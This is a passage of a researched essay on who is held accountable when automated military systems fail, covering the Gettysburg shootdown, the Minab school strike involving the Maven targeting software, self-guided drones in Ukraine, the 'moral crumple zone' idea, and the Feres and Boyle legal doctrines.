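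The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and added that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command about a month after the shootdown. It says it took action against everyone involved in operating the system but has withheld their names and penalties. The jets' crews had complained of an apparent lack of accountability. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" before the incident.

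The press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes: too little training together, too little forceful backup on the cruiser, and too little cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF system or the data link. Anyone who read only the release would conclude that people caused the failure while the machines worked properly.

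### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Within days, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible but had reached no final conclusion. Later in March, Secretary Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general officer from outside US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

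The fullest account of the inquiry's findings comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they describe many small failures. American intelligence had classified the site as a military compound years earlier. By 2017, new walls separated the school from the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place.

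Central Command's staff then entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had reduced much of the work on such lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated information, the officials said, though it's unclear why. Palantir, Maven's maker, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

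| Statement | Who makes it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry | Several reports agree, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting data were years out of date | The same officials | Commercial satellite images support it |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | The same officials | No published logs or report to check it against |
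| The software itself was at fault | Nobody directly involved, in public | Palantir denies it |
| The attack amounted to a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission | "Reasonable grounds", not a conviction |

AI therefore helped prepare the target list, but no public evidence shows that a model chose the school by itself or mistook it for a barracks. Staff reportedly used the language model Claude through Maven in the same campaign, but no published evidence connects it with this target. If the officials are right, the software passed on an old human error, and people assumed that it had checked for one. Maven's records could test this, because they would show the date on the target's entry, whether the screen displayed that date, and whether anyone opened a recent image before approving the strike.

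Other people had the means to catch the mistake. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that cuts under Hegseth had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no member of such a team reviewed the site. The review was not mandatory, and it's uncertain whether it would have caught the mistake. Whoever left the analyst's note outside the main database and whoever demanded more than 1,000 strikes in a day also affected the outcome, long before a launch crew received the coordinates.

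The UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". That wording matters because some courts convict for recklessness but not for negligence. But the mission cannot try anyone. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

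Nobody is publicly known to have lost a post or been charged over the strike. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the investigation's report until after the elections, although officials said it had been almost complete for months. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep calling the investigation unfinished.

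### Drones without a link to an operator

Two reports from Ukraine describe machines that may have attacked when nobody could intervene. The first is a June 2026 claim that ten drones attacked Russian soldiers after losing their link. It relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who as a developer has a commercial interest in such a story. Confirming it would require flight records or video from the drones.

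For the second, the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July, there is at least a physical object to examine. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. If it really had no antenna, nobody was steering by radio at the end. (A fibre-optic cable would also make an antenna unnecessary, but investigators would expect to find the spool.)

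The drone may have chosen its victims, or its crew may have entered the coordinates of a building before take-off. In the second case, the cameras and chip might only have compared the ground with a stored map to find the way without satellite navigation. The drone would then not be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selected the target. To decide between these explanations, investigators would search the chip's memory for a list of coordinates or for a program that recognises vehicles and people. A sharp turn towards a moving car just before impact would also suggest that the drone chose the target.

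Who is responsible depends on how the drone came to hit its target. If someone typed in the address of a civilian building, that person's intent is the main question, and the case resembles an ordinary artillery attack. If the drone searched for a target, prosecutors would have to ask what its commander knew about its errors and why the search area included civilians. Russia holds the orders, the test results and the names, so Ukraine may learn how the drone worked without learning who sent it. The June attack raises less of a legal problem if the account is true, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets. If the same software were used near a village, Ukrainian commanders would have to show what had limited its search.

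### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, an inquiry can blame the person working most closely with it, even though that person had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

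One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light showed that the control system had ordered a valve to shut, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut, when it was stuck open. They then made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, and early explanations focused on their error. Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots lost control in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving them to fly manually.

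A useful check on her claim is a case from Kuwait, where American radar missed an Iranian drone that killed six soldiers at a port on 1 March 2026. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an AP report, says that soldiers had left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, and that some had warned commanders about the building.

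| Case | What the machine did | What people could have done | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *John S. McCain* | Let one station take over the steering unnoticed | Press the override button, or rearrange the controls in open water | Captain convicted, several senior officers removed |
| *Gettysburg* | Failed to show that the jets were friendly | Report the faults, or stop the second shot | Captain removed, other penalties secret |
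| Kuwait | Missed an incoming drone | Strengthen or leave the building | Readable parts of the report recommend no discipline |
| Minab | Carried an old label onto a target list | Look at a recent image | None known |
| Zaporizhzhia | Attacked without a radio link | Depends on who or what chose the target | None known |

Elish's claim fits only part of this. The lee helmsman was nearest to the steering error, but the heaviest penalties went to the captain and his superiors, who had more control. In Kuwait and Minab, no one is known to have taken any blame. The claim fits the *Gettysburg* better, because the captain lost his command after acting on a false picture that faulty equipment had helped to create. No manufacturer or designer of the equipment is known to have been penalized in any of these cases.

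A captain might also deserve blame, since operators sometimes fail in their duty. The crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* had a button that would have restored the steering. On the *Gettysburg*, people knew about the IFF faults for weeks and did not report them properly. If an inquiry blamed only designers, crews would learn that reporting faults is somebody else's job. Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone, but it gives investigators a reason to check whether the person at the controls could have known about the danger, whether they had time to act, and how their actions compare with what other trained people would have done. By that test, the *McCain*'s captain deserves blame because he chose when to rearrange the controls, while the lee helmsman, who was tired and poorly trained, probably doesn't.

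Official rules tend to place final responsibility on the commander. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, makes commanders responsible for the effects of attacks in their area regardless of any automated tool they use, according to NDTV. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a case study for training British defence teams, describes a hypothetical commander who follows flawed AI advice and causes heavy civilian casualties. It says the developer and the organisation share accountability, but the commander remains "ultimately accountable". Such a rule makes someone answerable and encourages commanders to ask hard questions before they accept a system. But commanders become crumple zones in Elish's sense if they can't get the answers or refuse the system.

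### Why makers and the state are hard to sue

A reprimand does not compensate the soldier beside the gun who was wounded by the fragment. A civilian with a similar injury could sue the machine's owner for negligence and its maker for a defective design. An American soldier usually cannot sue the owner and may well lose a suit against the maker.

The rule that protects the state comes from *Feres v. United States* (1950). Rudolph Feres, a soldier, died in a barracks fire, and his family's lawyers argued that the Army should have known the heating was defective. A 1946 law let people sue the government for negligence, but the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover service members whose injuries arise from their service. The Court noted that soldiers and their families already receive military benefits without having to prove fault. Courts later added that such lawsuits would make judges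 second-guess military orders.

The wounded soldier would therefore receive medical care and perhaps a disability pension, but could not sue the Army for letting people dig near the gun. The result can be odd, as it was after the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker. In 2022 a federal court in New York attributed 80% of the fault to the destroyer and 20% to the tanker. The dead sailors' relatives could claim against the tanker's owner but not against the Navy.

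Manufacturers have a separate defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

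1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The maker warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the armed forces sometimes deliberately choose a more dangerous design, for example to save weight, and that makers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. If the Army had approved a specification under which the gun treats every drone without a code as hostile, and the maker had warned the Army about broken transmitters, the maker would probably win, even if a jury thought the design foolish.

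The defence is harder to apply to machine learning. If the Army specifies only that a classifier must recognise 95% of drones, and the company alone chooses the training images, it is doubtful that the government approved the feature that caused the error. A lawyer for the wounded soldier could therefore argue that the first condition is not met. The third condition also has a weakness, because it requires a company to disclose only the dangers it knows about. A company that tests less may have less to disclose and still keep the defence. A buyer can correct this by specifying the tests in the contract.

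Civilians abroad face further barriers because the law that permits negligence claims against the US government excludes harm from wartime combat and harm in foreign countries. After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1996 the United States agreed with Iran to pay the families $61.8 million, but only after Iran had brought a case against it at the International Court of Justice, and without admitting legal liability. Relatives of the children in Minab would probably need a similar agreement between governments.

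One reason for these rules is that a general choosing between two imperfect weapons should not have to guess which one a jury would prefer. Another is that a benefit paid within weeks may help a family more than a lawsuit that lasts for years. But lawsuits force defendants to produce documents, such as test reports and warnings from engineers. Without lawsuits, relatives depend largely on what the armed force decides to publish. The families of the six soldiers who died in Kuwait received a report of nearly 400 pages. The Army had blanked out more than 50 of those pages completely, and the families are asking for an outside investigation.
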